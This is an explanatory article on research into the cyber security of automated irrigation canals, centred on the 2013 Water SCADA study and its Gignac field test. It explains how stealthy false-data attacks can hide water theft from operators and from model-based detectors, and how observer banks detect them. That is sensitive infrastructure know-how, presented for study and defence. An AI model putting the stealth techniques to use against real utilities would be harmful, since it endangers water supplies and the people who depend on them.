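# Saurabh Amin and Alexandre Bayen's work on the cyber security of canal control systems

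## How an automated canal works and how the study came about

In an automated irrigation canal, computers open and close motorized gates to deliver water to farms. Sensors along the canal measure water levels and flows and send the readings to the computers, which use them to control the gates. The sensors, communication links and operator software together form a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Utilities also use SCADA systems to run drinking-water networks, sewage pumps and electricity grids.

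In the two-part study *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems* (2013), Saurabh Amin, Xavier Litrico, Shankar Sastry and Alexandre Bayen examined attacks in which someone feeds a canal's SCADA system false data to take water. Part I examines how far a thief can hide withdrawals from the operator and includes a field test on the Gignac canal in southern France. Part II presents a detection scheme that checks the reported data against the physics of the flow.

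Water theft is a useful test of security for any physical system controlled over a network, because the thief must physically remove water from the canal. When water leaves, the level drops, the automatic gates respond, and an operator who knows how much water went in can in principle work out that some is missing. To stay hidden, the thief must falsify the data in a way that agrees with the laws of flow, which the defender can also use to check the data. An attacker on a power grid or a chemical plant faces the same kind of constraint from different physical laws.

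Amin's 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, places the canal work in a gap between control engineering and computer security. Control engineers had methods for keeping a system running when parts of it fail, but these did not cover deliberate attacks. Computer security specialists studied such attacks but left out sensors, actuators and their interaction with the physical process.

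### Theft and sabotage on working canals

People can steal canal water without using a computer. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Panoche Water District General Manager Conspired to Illegally Divert Federal Water* describes a case in California that ran from about 1992 to April 2015. District staff found that federal water was leaking from the Delta-Mendota Canal, through a sealed structure, into a parallel canal that the district managed. On the general manager's orders, they unsealed the structure's 24-inch pipe and drew water whenever they wanted it. A contractor's staff discovered the flow during routine checks. According to the IRS's *Former water district general manager pleads guilty to conspiracy* (2024), the manager admitted conspiring to take federally owned water. Such a simple theft lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that at least some operators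 have not tracked their water closely.

Part I cites another Californian case, in which the target was a control system. The Tehama-Colusa Canal Authority operates two federally owned canals on the west side of the Sacramento Valley. The canals are part of a scheme that irrigates about 98,000 acres (40,000 hectares), according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Sacramento Canals Unit Project*. On 15 November 2007 a former electrical supervisor of the authority was under indictment for damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Control Global's *More security fun* (2007) quotes the charge, which alleged that the accused had installed unauthorised software on the SCADA system and damaged the computer that the authority used to divert water from the Sacramento River. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector*, by Hassanzadeh, Rasekh and colleagues (2020), reports that the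 incident cost the authority more than $5,000 and that staff could still run the canals by hand.

Published accounts disagree about how the case ended. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that the accused received ten years in prison and a fine. The trade magazine Control Engineering printed the same ten-year sentence in July 2009 and then withdrew it. Its *Retraction and correction* states that no court had convicted or sentenced the accused, who had pleaded not guilty, denied all wrongdoing and expected a trial in 2010. Control Global had reported in 2007 that the accused faced ten years, so later writers may have reported a possible sentence as an actual one, and the case is best cited as an allegation.

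It is also weak evidence for the kind of attack Amin and his co-authors studied. The charge concerned damage to a computer, and these accounts describe no stolen water or false readings. Operators at Tehama-Colusa could switch to manual control because they knew something was wrong. The authority that runs California's automated Friant-Kern Canal can also operate it by hand in an outage, according to SJV Water's *Pixley Irrigation District ‘hacking’ incident still under investigation*. But manual control does little against an attacker whose false data look normal, because operators have no reason to switch to it.

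### Pools, gates and two layers of control

Gates divide a canal into *pools*, the stretches of water between one gate and the next. Farmers and secondary canals draw water from a pool through side outlets called *offtakes*. Many offtakes work by gravity, so the flow through them rises and falls with the level in the pool. Operators therefore hold the level steady to keep deliveries steady, and they usually control the level at the downstream end of each pool.

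A *proportional-integral controller*, or PI controller, can do this without a person at the gate. Let r be the target level, y(t) the measured level and e(t) = r - y(t) the error. In one common arrangement, the controller adjusts the gate at the upstream end of the pool so that the inflow is

q_in(t) = q_0 + K_P e(t) + K_I ∫ e(s) ds,

where q_0 is the normal inflow, K_P and K_I are fixed gains, and the integral runs from the moment the controller starts up to time t. The proportional term responds to the present error: if the level is low, more water comes in. The integral term adds up past error, and it keeps growing for as long as the level stays below target. With the proportional term alone, a steady extra withdrawal would leave the level permanently a little low. The integral term removes that remaining error. Engineers can also control the level from the gate at the downstream end,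 in which case the gate opens when the level is too high.

These controllers make up the *regulatory layer*. The *supervisory layer* above it monitors the canal for faults and, in the 2013 study, for attacks. In the thesis, Amin models the regulatory layer as PI controllers distributed along the canal and the supervisory layer as a diagnostic program with an approximate model of the flow. The program compares the data it receives from the field with the model's predictions and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough.

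The hardware of a SCADA system is divided in a similar way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that small computers at each site read the sensors and move the gates, while a central station collects their data and gives operators a screen for sending commands. Designers built many of the devices and protocols in these systems without encryption or access control. If both layers depend on the same sensor readings, one false reading can mislead both the controller at the gate and the program meant to detect the error.

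### The integrator-delay model

To predict a level, the supervisory layer needs a model of the pool. The simplest useful one is the *integrator-delay model*:

dy/dt = a[q_in(t - d) - q_out(t) - p(t)].

Here y is the water level at the downstream end of the pool, in metres, and dy/dt is the rate at which it changes. The inflow through the upstream gate is q_in and the outflow through the downstream gate is q_out, both in cubic metres per second. The delay d is the time a change in inflow takes to reach the downstream end, and p is an unmeasured withdrawal through an offtake. The constant a is the inverse of the pool's backwater area, the surface area of the part of the pool where the downstream gate holds the water back and the surface is nearly level. The larger this area, the smaller the constant and the more slowly the level responds to any imbalance in flow.

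The equation is a water budget with a time lag. Suppose a hypothetical pool has a backwater area of 10,000 square metres and a delay of ten minutes. If someone opens an offtake and draws 100 litres per second while the gates stay still, the level falls by 3.6 centimetres an hour. When the controller responds by letting in more water at the top, the extra water takes ten minutes to affect the level at the bottom.

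That lag limits how high the controller's gains can be. If they are too high, the controller keeps adding water to correct an error that water already on its way will remove, and the level starts to oscillate. With the proportional term alone and a steady outflow, the loop is stable only while the product a K_P d is less than π/2. In the invented pool, this limits the extra inflow to about 0.26 cubic metres per second for each centimetre of error.

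The equation also shows how accurate readings would reveal a theft. If p is constant and the PI controller has brought the level back to target, dy/dt is zero and q_in must equal q_out + p. The controller is replacing the stolen water, so the level looks normal, but q_in stays higher than q_out by p. A supervisory program with trustworthy flow data can look for that gap, which gives a thief a reason to falsify the data.

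Hydraulic engineers start from a much fuller description, the Saint-Venant or shallow water equations. For a channel without offtakes they are

∂W/∂t + ∂Q/∂x = 0,

∂Q/∂t + ∂(Q²/W)/∂x + gW(∂Y/∂x + J - I) = 0,

where x is distance along the canal, W the cross-sectional area of the water, Q the flow, Y the depth, g the acceleration due to gravity, I the slope of the bed and J the loss of energy to friction per metre. The first equation states that water is conserved. The second balances the momentum of the water against gravity, pressure and friction. Together they give the depth and flow at every point of the pool and at every moment.

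Engineers simplify these equations into the integrator-delay model in two steps. They first linearise the equations, which means keeping only small departures from a steady flow, and then keep only the slow changes. Over periods much longer than a wave takes to cross the pool, the water behaves much like a reservoir at the end of a delay. In *Stealthy deception attacks on water SCADA systems*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2010) used both the linearised equations and a low-frequency approximation of them. They drew on earlier work, including a 2004 paper by Litrico and the control engineer Vincent Fromion on approximating channel flow for controller design.

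The short equation leaves out waves that travel between the gates, and its values of a and d hold only near the flow for which engineers worked them out. It treats every withdrawal as if it happened at the downstream end, because p carries no delay, whereas the effect of a real offtake further up takes time to arrive. It also treats p as independent of the level, although the flow through a gravity offtake varies with the level. In *Flatness-based control of open-channel flow in an irrigation canal using SCADA*, a controller on the Gignac canal calculated the inflow needed to produce a chosen flow downstream. Allowing offtake flows to vary with the level cut its steady-state error from 6.2% to 1%. An error of several per cent can make a small theft hard to detect.

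### The Gignac canal

The Gignac canal takes water from the Hérault River, near Montpellier, and splits into a right-bank and a left-bank branch. It is a working irrigation canal that researchers may use for experiments at certain times of the year. A team at Cemagref, a French public research institute for agriculture and the environment, began the research project in 2000. The French state, the region, the department and the regional water agency funded it up to 2006, according to Malaterre and Chateau in *SCADA Interface of the SIC Software for Easy Real Time Application*. The twelve partners were three consulting companies, four control laboratories, three engineering schools and universities, the canal's manager and Cemagref.

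The manager took part because new laws required the canal to draw less water from the river and to modernise some of its secondary channels (Vion, Kulesza and Malaterre, 2007, *Modernization project and scientific platform on the Gignac Canal*). The researchers wanted to test controllers on a real canal, since these had so far run only in simulation. Designers usually leave some real conditions out of their calculations, such as the physical limits of sensors and gates, late messages, equipment failures and errors in the model.

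Malaterre and Chateau count 13 field stations but list only 12: the intake on the river, the point where the canal divides, four stations on each branch, a radio station and a trailer of instruments that researchers can move to the site of an experiment. Staff can watch the main canals and operate the gates from the manager's office.

For every experiment, researchers must first run their controller on a hydraulic simulation of the canal. They may run it on the real canal, with the same code and settings, only after the manager and Cemagref have approved its behaviour in chosen scenarios. Malaterre and Chateau describe one experiment in which a program disturbed the flow with a series of gate movements, calculated controller settings from the response, and then followed a new target quickly, all without human intervention. By 2007 the platform had been in routine use for three years.

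This history helped the study of false data because the researchers had a real canal, with real noise and delays, and years of experience modelling it. It also limits the study, because an outsider planning a theft on an ordinary canal would probably know much less about the flow, and the canal's operator might have fewer sensors to detect the theft.

### From the 2010 paper to the 2013 study

The security side of the work began at Berkeley. In 2008 the computer scientist Alvaro Cárdenas, with Amin and Sastry, asked how control systems differ from other computers that need protection. Their paper, *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, proposed a mathematical framework for attacks on control systems and set out two research problems, detecting an attack and surviving one. The canal gave Amin and Sastry a concrete system on which to study detection.

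Amin was then a doctoral student in systems engineering at Berkeley, and by 2013 he was in the department of civil and environmental engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the biography with his *Resilient Design of Networked Infrastructure Systems*, his field is the control of large infrastructure networks for transport, water and energy. Sastry, a control theorist, and Bayen, who works on the control of systems such as traffic and water, were professors at Berkeley. Litrico specialized in controlling open channels at the French water research unit G-EAU. Pierre-Olivier Malaterre, who headed the team behind the Gignac platform, worked in the same unit, which probably explains why a Berkeley project on cyber attacks involved a canal in the south of France.

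The four presented their first canal results at a conference on hybrid systems in Stockholm in April 2010. They described two ways to falsify data and hide withdrawals, one using the linearised flow equations and the other using the simpler approximation with a PI controller. Amin and colleagues tested the attack in simulation and then at Gignac, where they took water undetected until the attack ended. They discussed the limits of detection only briefly.

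Amin's thesis of the following year focuses more on defence. In it, he develops a detection scheme for canals that uses observers, which are programs that estimate the state of the water from a model and the available measurements. He also studies the security of a benchmark chemical plant and of the software that estimates the state of a power grid. In a theoretical chapter on incentives, he finds that when the operators of connected systems each decide how much to spend on security, they tend to spend less than would be best for the group, because part of the benefit goes to the others.

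The two 2013 papers cover attacks on the canal and their detection separately. Both appeared in the September issue of *IEEE Transactions on Control Systems Technology*, a control engineering journal, but in reverse order, with the fifteen-page paper on detection nearly 300 pages before the eight-page paper on the attack. The same four researchers wrote the 2010 paper and both 2013 papers, so the canal results are their joint work. The thesis is the only one of these works that Amin wrote alone.

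## Deception attacks, stealth and the Gignac field test

In a *deception attack*, someone replaces true sensor readings or control commands with false ones. A canal operator's screen might then show a pool at its target level while the real level is falling. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues assume that an attacker who has taken over a sensor can make it report any value within its normal range. Ordinary fault-checking software can easily detect values outside that range.

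A *denial-of-service attack* stops data from arriving, for example by jamming a radio link. The gap in the data is a warning, and the controller can carry on with the last value it received. Cárdenas and colleagues compared denial-of-service and deception attacks in a simulated chemical plant, whose reactor normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kilopascals and becomes unsafe above 3,000. When the pressure sensor gave a falsely low reading, the controller turned down the valve that releases gas, and the real pressure passed 3,000 after about 20 hours. When they cut off the data for 20 hours instead, the pressure never went above 2,900 in 20 runs. They advised plant operators to prioritize protection against false data.

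Some attacks on water systems are hard for operators to miss. In July 2026, hackers tried to take over the controllers of pumps and valves in at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The utilities shut down the control computers and sent staff to run the equipment by hand, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*.

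A broken sensor also produces false readings, and Sastry notes in the lecture slides *Towards a Theory of Resilient CPS Systems* that failures caused by attacks and by accidents are difficult or costly to distinguish. Engineers have mostly designed protections for faults that occur randomly and independently of each other, but an attacker who knows how the fault detector works can choose several false values that agree with one another and stay within the detector's limits.

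Water can be stolen without false data, as when staff at Panoche opened a pipe and took it. Sastry classes an unauthorised withdrawal as a physical fault, along with leaks and failed gates. The attack studied on the Gignac canal combined a physical withdrawal with false data to hide it. The slides, citing the canal's manager, list similar earlier thefts of water there by compromising sensors, as well as tampering with controllers and the theft of solar panels. They give no dates or volumes, so these cases show that the threat was real on this canal but not how much water was lost.

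### How a false level affects the controller

A PI controller works from the reported level. If that level stays at the target, the proportional term makes no correction and the integral term stops growing, whatever the real level is. In the hypothetical pool described earlier, a thief drawing 100 litres per second would lower the real level by nearly 29 centimetres in eight hours without the gates moving. Gravity offtakes would deliver less as the level fell, so farmers might notice the loss before the operator did.

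False readings can also make the controller act wrongly. If the reported level is higher than the true level, a controller at the upstream gate cuts the inflow to a pool that may already be short of water. If it is lower, the controller lets in water that the pool does not need.

At Avencq, the site of the Gignac test, the controller moves a gate to hold the level just upstream of it. Sastry describes withdrawals through offtakes as disturbances that this controller should reject, but it has no information about who is taking the water or whether they have permission. When the level readings are correct, a withdrawal above the gate lowers the level, the gate closes a little, and the pool recovers while users downstream get less water. If a false reading stays at the target, the gate does not move and the pool keeps losing water.

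### Stealth depends on the detector

One detector can miss an attack that another easily catches, depending on what each measures, how it checks the measurements and how large a discrepancy sets off its alarm.

Sometimes an attacker stays hidden only because nobody is monitoring the physical process. In April 2025 someone interfered with the Risevatnet dam in Norway. WaterWorld's *Water infrastructure at risk* (2025) attributes the failure to detect the manipulation to this lack of monitoring, and recommends sensors that are independent of the control network.

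Designers of a detector that compares readings with a model must choose an alarm threshold. Cárdenas and colleagues used a detector that subtracts an allowance for normal error from each discrepancy and adds up the results over time. Raising the threshold reduces the chance of a false alarm exponentially, but it also lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without detection. The longer attackers want to stay below the threshold, the closer they must keep each false reading to the value the model predicts.

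In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo distinguish static monitors, which check each set of readings on its own, from dynamic monitors, which also check how the readings change over time. On a standard 14-node model of a power grid, an attacker could fool a static monitor by falsifying as few as four measurements. A dynamic monitor could detect any falsification, however many measurements the attacker altered, provided that one particular reading was trustworthy. A model of the flow can help a canal's supervisory layer in the same way, since a water level that looks plausible on its own may be impossible given the level and gate positions ten minutes earlier.

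### When no detector can help

Pasqualetti and colleagues also give a general condition under which an attack escapes every monitor that uses the same measurements. Let z(x, u, t) be the readings at time t when the system starts in state x and the attacker applies the attack u. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, x_1 and x_2, such that

z(x_1, u, t) = z(x_2, 0, t) at every time t,

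where 0 stands for no attack. The readings are then exactly those that the system could have produced without an attack, had it started in state x_2. A monitor that always gives the same answer to the same data cannot separate the two cases. If it raises an alarm during the attack, it would also raise one in normal operation.

The result applies to linear systems, in which the effects of the starting state and the attack simply add up. The condition can therefore also be written as

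z(x_1 - x_2, u, t) = 0 at every time t.

The effects of the attack and of some starting state must cancel in every reading taken while the monitor is running. This requirement is demanding because a single reading in which they do not cancel violates it.

A monitor with true values for a canal pool's level, inflow and outflow can use the water budget to calculate how much water is withdrawn. An attacker who can falsify all three values can make the budget balance without the stolen water, and then no calculation on those data alone can reveal the theft. But the outflow from one pool is the inflow to the next, so a false outflow that balances one pool's budget leaves the next pool's unbalanced unless the attacker falsifies data there as well.

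Pasqualetti and colleagues cite earlier work on the vulnerability of open channels and add their own example of water theft, in a model of a city supply network with 96 junctions, 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors. Their attacker took water from a reservoir undetected while falsifying one of the seven sensors and interfering with a pump. An attacker therefore does not always have to control most of the measurements. The number they need to control depends on where the sensors are and which of them the theft affects.

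Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that adding a secret test signal to the system and looking for the response does not help the defender in the worst case. If an undetectable attack exists, the attacker can design it without knowing the test signal. An attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, and noise also allows further attacks whose effects look like ordinary measurement error. More attacks can therefore go undetected on a real canal than the exact condition suggests. Canal flow is also only approximately linear, and only near a steady state, so the theorem applies only approximately to canals.

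### How much a thief would need to know

Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems—Part I*, assume an attacker who knows how the water responds to gates and withdrawals. The attacker also knows the parameters of the diagnostic scheme, which would include its alarm threshold, and has the sensor and control signals.

They call this approach conservative. Cárdenas and colleagues, who make the same three assumptions about the chemical plant, explain that such a powerful attacker may be unrealistic in some cases, but a system that remains safe against one will be safe in a wide range of others. A detector that catches the best-informed attacker should also catch an ignorant one, because the informed attacker could have chosen any attack the ignorant one would make.

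This reasoning supports claims about defence, but Part I demonstrates an attack, and assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge makes the attack easier. A thief with only a rough idea of the canal may fail to hide a withdrawal that a fully informed thief could hide. It is therefore fair to object that few real attackers know so much, and the answer depends on how much of this knowledge the attack needs.

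Some people already have much of the knowledge a stealthy attack requires. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that passwords and encryption do little against insiders with authorised access, and cite the attack on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia. The man accused at Tehama-Colusa was a former electrical supervisor, and a general manager carried out the theft at Panoche. Such people know the gates and the staff's routines, although nothing in these cases suggests that any of them could model the flow or knew a detector's settings.

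A stealthy attack may not require an exact model of the system. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) tested false data on real power-grid control software. Attacks calculated from a linear model corrupted the chosen measurements without setting off an alarm, even when the false values were large. Besides this model, the attacker needed to know certain limits in the software and the values it substituted for missing measurements.

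More recently, Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, designed attacks on water pipe networks that require even less knowledge. The attacker needs to know only the targeted sensors and their hydraulic connections. In simulations of two benchmark networks, these attacks raised operating costs and changed the flows for extended periods without detection. Changes spread differently in pressurized pipes than in an open canal, and the attacks were not carried out on real equipment. Still, the results weaken the view that an attacker needs a model of the whole system to stay hidden.

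Attackers without a model can also replay old, genuine readings. A secret test signal can expose the replay because the old readings contain no response to it. The signal fails against an attacker with full knowledge, so the assumptions in Part I do affect which defences appear to work.

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system, their access to its data and their ability to disrupt it. Part I assumes that the thief knows the canal and the detector, has live access to the data and can alter them. Live access is probably the hardest of these to get on many canals. Knowledge of the detector is not always needed, since a canal without a model-based detector has no detector settings to learn. The sensor thefts that the manager reported at Gignac may have required no knowledge of hydraulics.

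In *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems—Part II*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2013) discuss the knowledge and effort that a successful deception attack requires, and how critical different sensor measurements are for detection. According to Sastry's slides, which include recommendations to the European Commission and Cemagref, false data from sensors in one place do not degrade the whole canal, but attacks on the sensors of several pools can evade detection. Sensors close to the offtakes are critical. A canal operator can therefore make theft harder, without keeping the hydraulics secret, by protecting the readings that a thief would have to falsify. Encryption alone will not do this because, according to the slides, it keeps data confidential but does not guarantee that nobody has changed them.

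### The simulation and the field test

Amin and colleagues presented a simulation and a field test of their attack in 2010. For the simulation, they designed the attack with a simplified model of the canal and a PI controller, then tested it with a program that solves the shallow water equations. This partly tested how much an attacker needs to know about the canal, because the attacker's model was cruder than the simulated canal. A simulation leaves out much of what might expose a thief, such as faulty sensors, sticking gates and late messages.

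The Gignac canal has an 8-kilometre feeder canal, a 15-kilometre right branch and a 30-kilometre left branch, with level and velocity sensors, motorized gates and wireless links. Sastry dates the field test to 12 October 2009 and places it on the Avencq pool. The test was meant to show whether the attack would work on a physical canal. According to *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, the researchers attacked both the sensors and the actuators, which move the gates.

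The attack succeeded, and Amin and colleagues took water undetected until it ended. False data can hide a fall in water level only while they are being sent, so any drop would have appeared on the operator's screen once the true readings returned. Amin's thesis adds that the experiment revealed new vulnerabilities in the canal's SCADA system as it was then. Part I also reports a field attack at Gignac, probably the same one.

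The one successful attack shows that the noise, delays and modelling errors of a working canal do not always expose such a theft. A failed attack would have proved less, since a better one might have worked. The test is also stronger evidence than the thefts the canal's manager reported, because the researchers knew what they had changed and could compare the data with what the water was actually doing.

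But the test covered one pool, with the monitoring in place that day. The water level would fall faster in a pool with a smaller backwater area, and more sensors might reveal the theft. The researchers also had permission to use the system, so their success doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get in or how often anyone tries. A single test also doesn't show that a thief could keep taking water for a whole season. The longer a withdrawal goes on, the more likely it is that a farmer runs short, a staff member reads a gauge on the bank, or someone compares the water taken from the river with the water delivered.

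## Detecting and locating an attack with a model of the flow

Comparing the water that enters a canal with the water it delivers can reveal theft, but often only slowly. A monitoring method for the Canal de Provence, also in southern France, makes this comparison with daily measurements. Bedjaoui, Litrico and colleagues (2008) point out in *Static and Dynamic Data Reconciliation for an Irrigation Canal* that the method ignores how water moves along the canal, so it cannot detect errors as they happen.

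In Part II, Amin and colleagues present a scheme that uses a model of the flow to predict the water level in each pool. The difference between the reported level and the prediction is the *residual*, and a large residual sets off an alarm. To find the cause, the supervisory layer runs several *observers*, the estimating programs from Amin's thesis. Each observer is unaffected by one kind of fault or attack and responds to the others, so the pattern of alarms indicates the cause.

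### From a prediction to an alarm

The simplest prediction uses the integrator-delay model without the unknown withdrawal p:

dŷ/dt = a[q_in(t - d) - q_out(t)],

where ŷ is the predicted level. Let R(t) = y(t) - ŷ(t) be the residual. If the readings, the flows and the model's constants are all correct, subtracting the prediction from the full model leaves

dR/dt = -a p(t).

The residual does not depend on the flows through the gates, so it grows at the same rate whether or not the controller responds to the theft. Even when the controller has brought the level back to its target, the model includes the extra inflow and therefore predicts a rising level. With a model that used only past levels, a steady level would appear normal. In *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on control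 systems and got better results from models that used both commands and readings.

The simulated canal in Bedjaoui, Litrico and colleagues (2006), *H infinity observer for time-delay systems*, has a = 0.0000321 per square metre, which corresponds to a backwater area of about 31,000 square metres. If a thief draws 0.1 cubic metres per second and the flows through the gates stay the same, the level falls by about 1.2 centimetres an hour. An alarm with a threshold of 3 centimetres goes off after about 2.6 hours, when the thief has taken about 935 cubic metres.

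Now suppose nobody is stealing, but the model overestimates the net inflow by 0.05 cubic metres per second, perhaps because it leaves out seepage. The residual grows half as fast and sets off a false alarm after about 5.2 hours. Doubling the threshold to 6 centimetres would delay the false alarm to 10.4 hours, but would also delay detection of the theft to 5.2 hours. Any fixed threshold has this problem, because errors accumulate in a prediction that ignores new level readings.

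### How an observer corrects itself

An observer limits this drift by using each new reading to correct its estimate. In the simplest case,

dŷ/dt = a[q_in(t - d) - q_out(t)] + L R(t),

where the gain L sets how strongly the observer corrects itself. With a steady withdrawal, the residual no longer grows forever but settles at -a p/L. If L is 1 per hour, the theft in the example produces a residual of about 1.2 centimetres, ignoring the sign, and the model error produces one of about 0.6. A threshold of 1 centimetre would catch the theft without a false alarm.

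But a model error can also hide a theft. If the model underestimates the net inflow by 0.05 cubic metres per second, the error cancels half of the 0.1 that the thief takes, and the residual is only 0.6 centimetres. To avoid false alarms, the operator must set the threshold above the largest residual that model error alone can cause. Even with perfect sensors, a withdrawal is then certain to cross the threshold only if it is more than twice the largest model error. In this example, the withdrawal would have to exceed 0.1 cubic metres per second.

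This is the main reason accurate models matter. If a detector's model improved as much as the Gignac controller described earlier, from an error of 6.2% to 1%, the smallest theft the detector was certain to catch on a canal carrying 1 cubic metre per second would fall from about 124 litres per second to 20.

Weyer and Bastin tested a leak detector on data from an irrigation channel. The detector compared changes in water level with the known inflow and outflow and added up the discrepancies. It found leaks quickly and tolerated errors in the model's parameters. An operator with a poor model may therefore be able to catch large losses, although small ones could be indistinguishable from the model's error.

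A better model does not help if the thief controls the readings it depends on. In the example, a sensor that always reports the predicted level gives a residual of zero however much water the thief takes. But a thief who does not know exactly what the model predicts must guess the level more closely to avoid detection when the model is more accurate.

### Choosing gains when water arrives late

In a canal with several pools, an observer estimates all the levels together. A gate movement changes the level just above the gate almost at once but reaches the far end of the next pool several minutes later. The observer therefore has to use old data as well as new. For a canal with two delays, its estimation error ε, the difference between the true and estimated levels, follows an equation of the form

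dε/dt = F_0 ε(t) + F_1 ε(t - d_1) + F_2 ε(t - d_2) + the effect of any fault.

The matrices F_0, F_1 and F_2 depend on the gains. With badly chosen gains, the observer can keep correcting errors it has already dealt with, as a PI controller does when its gain is too high. The estimate then oscillates or drifts away from the true level even when nothing is wrong.

Amin and colleagues choose the gains by solving a *linear matrix inequality*. This requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be, for example, negative definite, the matrix equivalent of a negative number. Such problems are convex, which means that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and standard software can solve them efficiently. With these gains, the estimation error dies away despite the delays when there is no fault.

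The inequality in Part II is *delay-dependent*, which means it takes into account how long the delays can be. A test that didn't depend on their length would have to guarantee stability for delays of any size, so it would reject many observers that work well on a real canal. Bedjaoui and colleagues also allowed the delays in their 2006 design to vary within known limits, which is useful because the time water takes to travel through a canal pool changes with the flow.

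### A bank of observers

A single residual may show that something is wrong without showing where. In 2005, Koenig, Bedjaoui and Litrico designed a bank of observers to solve this problem for gate faults, in *Unknown Input Observers Design for Time-Delay Systems*. Each observer treats a fault at one gate as an unknown input and combines the data so that the fault's effect cancels out. The researchers modelled a stretch of the Gignac canal with delays of 846.5 and 707.5 seconds, and simulated errors of 1 centimetre in the gate positions. In the equations of the observer designed to ignore faults at gate 1, the coefficient for such a fault was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding, while the coefficient for a fault at gate 2 was about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Only a fault at gate 2 therefore moved that observer's residual.

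With two observers, the pattern is as follows.

| Condition | Residual of observer 1 | Residual of observer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Near zero | Near zero |
| Fault at gate 1 | Near zero | Large |
| Fault at gate 2 | Large | Near zero |

Exact cancellation is possible only if the measurements show the effects of each fault distinctly enough, which they do not always do. Bedjaoui and colleagues relaxed the requirement in 2006. Their observers do not have to ignore a fault completely but must keep its effect on the residual below a set limit:

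∫ R(t)² dt < γ² ∫ f(t)² dt,

where f is the fault the observer should ignore and γ is the limit. A smaller γ means that the observer ignores the fault more thoroughly. They set γ to 1, after rescaling the variables so that they had no units, and used a linear matrix inequality to find gains that met this limit and kept the estimation error stable.

The observer for gate 1 gave a weight of 0.98 to the level reading from the first pool, which the gate feeds, and 0.51 to the reading from the second pool. An estimate that follows a reading so closely rarely differs much from it, so a fault that mainly affects the first pool changes the residual only slightly.

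Bedjaoui and colleagues tested the bank on two simulated pools, each about 3,000 metres long with a delay of 647 seconds. They introduced a 3-centimetre error at the first gate after 3 hours and another at the second gate after 9 hours. The two faults did not overlap. Before the first fault, both residuals tended towards zero. The first fault then moved only the residual of observer 2, and the second moved only that of observer 1, as in the table.

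The bank of observers worked even though it used the integrator-delay model, which is simpler than the full Saint-Venant equations used to simulate the canal. But the faults were large. With the gate coefficient in the 2006 paper, a 3-centimetre error changes the flow by about 0.54 cubic metres per second, more than five times the theft in the worked example. The test therefore does not show that the bank could locate a theft as small as the one in the example.

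Later researchers applied this kind of fault detection outside irrigation. *Modeling and fault diagnosis of flat inland navigation canals* (2018) used a refined integrator-delay model to detect and isolate faults in two level sensors and a gate on a shipping canal in northern France.

The table is less suited to attacks than to accidents. Koenig and colleagues assumed that only one gate fails at a time, because they considered the chance of a second simultaneous fault infinitesimal. This is reasonable for a piece of wood caught under a gate, but an attacker can interfere with two gates at once. Both residuals would then usually be large, so the operator would know that something was wrong but not where. An attacker who knew the model well enough might also choose the two changes so that their effects partly cancelled.

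### Telling theft from a faulty gate or sensor

Even when a bank finds the right gate, it may not identify what went wrong there. Bedjaoui and colleagues (2006) calculate the flow through the gate between two pools as

q = b y + k u + c y',

where y and y' are the levels above and below the gate and u is the gate opening, all measured as departures from normal. An error in any of these three values makes the calculated flow wrong. So does an unmeasured withdrawal next to the gate. All four can therefore enter the flow equation in the same way, and the pool below gets less water than the model expects whether a branch is blocking the gate, a level sensor is wrong or somebody has opened an offtake.

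Small sensor errors and small thefts can look alike. In the 2006 paper, b is 29.05 and k is 18.11 square metres per second, so the withdrawal of 0.1 cubic metres per second has the same effect on the flow as a 3.4-millimetre error in the upper level or a 5.5-millimetre error in the gate opening. On the Gignac canal, Bedjaoui and colleagues estimated standard errors of 7 millimetres for level readings and 5 millimetres for gate positions. The gate they studied was only 1.53 metres wide, so an error of the same size would correspond to less water. Random errors tend to average out over time, but a steady theft does not.

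In their 2008 paper, Bedjaoui and colleagues separated the causes by combining a check at the gate with a check of the whole pool. They calculated the flow at the gate in three ways: from the gate opening and the levels on either side, from the level below the gate alone, and from the speed of the water. If a sensor or the gate is faulty, the three results should disagree. A withdrawal further up the pool does not make them disagree, because it does not change how the flow through the gate depends on the levels and the gate opening.

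The check of the whole pool uses a model of the moving water and responds to both faults and withdrawals. An alarm in the pool but not at the gate suggests a withdrawal, while alarms at both suggest faulty equipment. With real data from the pool between Belbezet and Partiteur on the Gignac canal, the combined method could distinguish withdrawals from faults. It also showed that the formula relating water level to flow had become less accurate over time.

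Both checks raise an alarm when a discrepancy exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. Noise alone will cross this threshold in about one check out of twenty. An operator who ran one such check every 15 minutes would get nearly five false alarms a day, and staff might begin to ignore them.

A thief who falsifies data can also mislead the operator about the cause of an alarm. If the false level disagrees with the speed of the water at the gate, the combined method will indicate a faulty sensor. Staff may then replace the sensor while the withdrawal continues. The alarm is useful only if staff consider that someone may have changed the reading deliberately.

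### Part II's tests and the most important sensors

Part II extends the observer bank from faults to attacks. Amin and colleagues use a general model that represents both sensor and gate faults and deception attacks through the communication network. They tested the scheme on a range of attacks, concentrating on thieves who take water through offtakes while trying to stay hidden. They show that accurate models of the flow help to detect both physical faults and cyber attacks. This agrees with the worked example, where the model's error limits how small a theft the detector can reliably catch.

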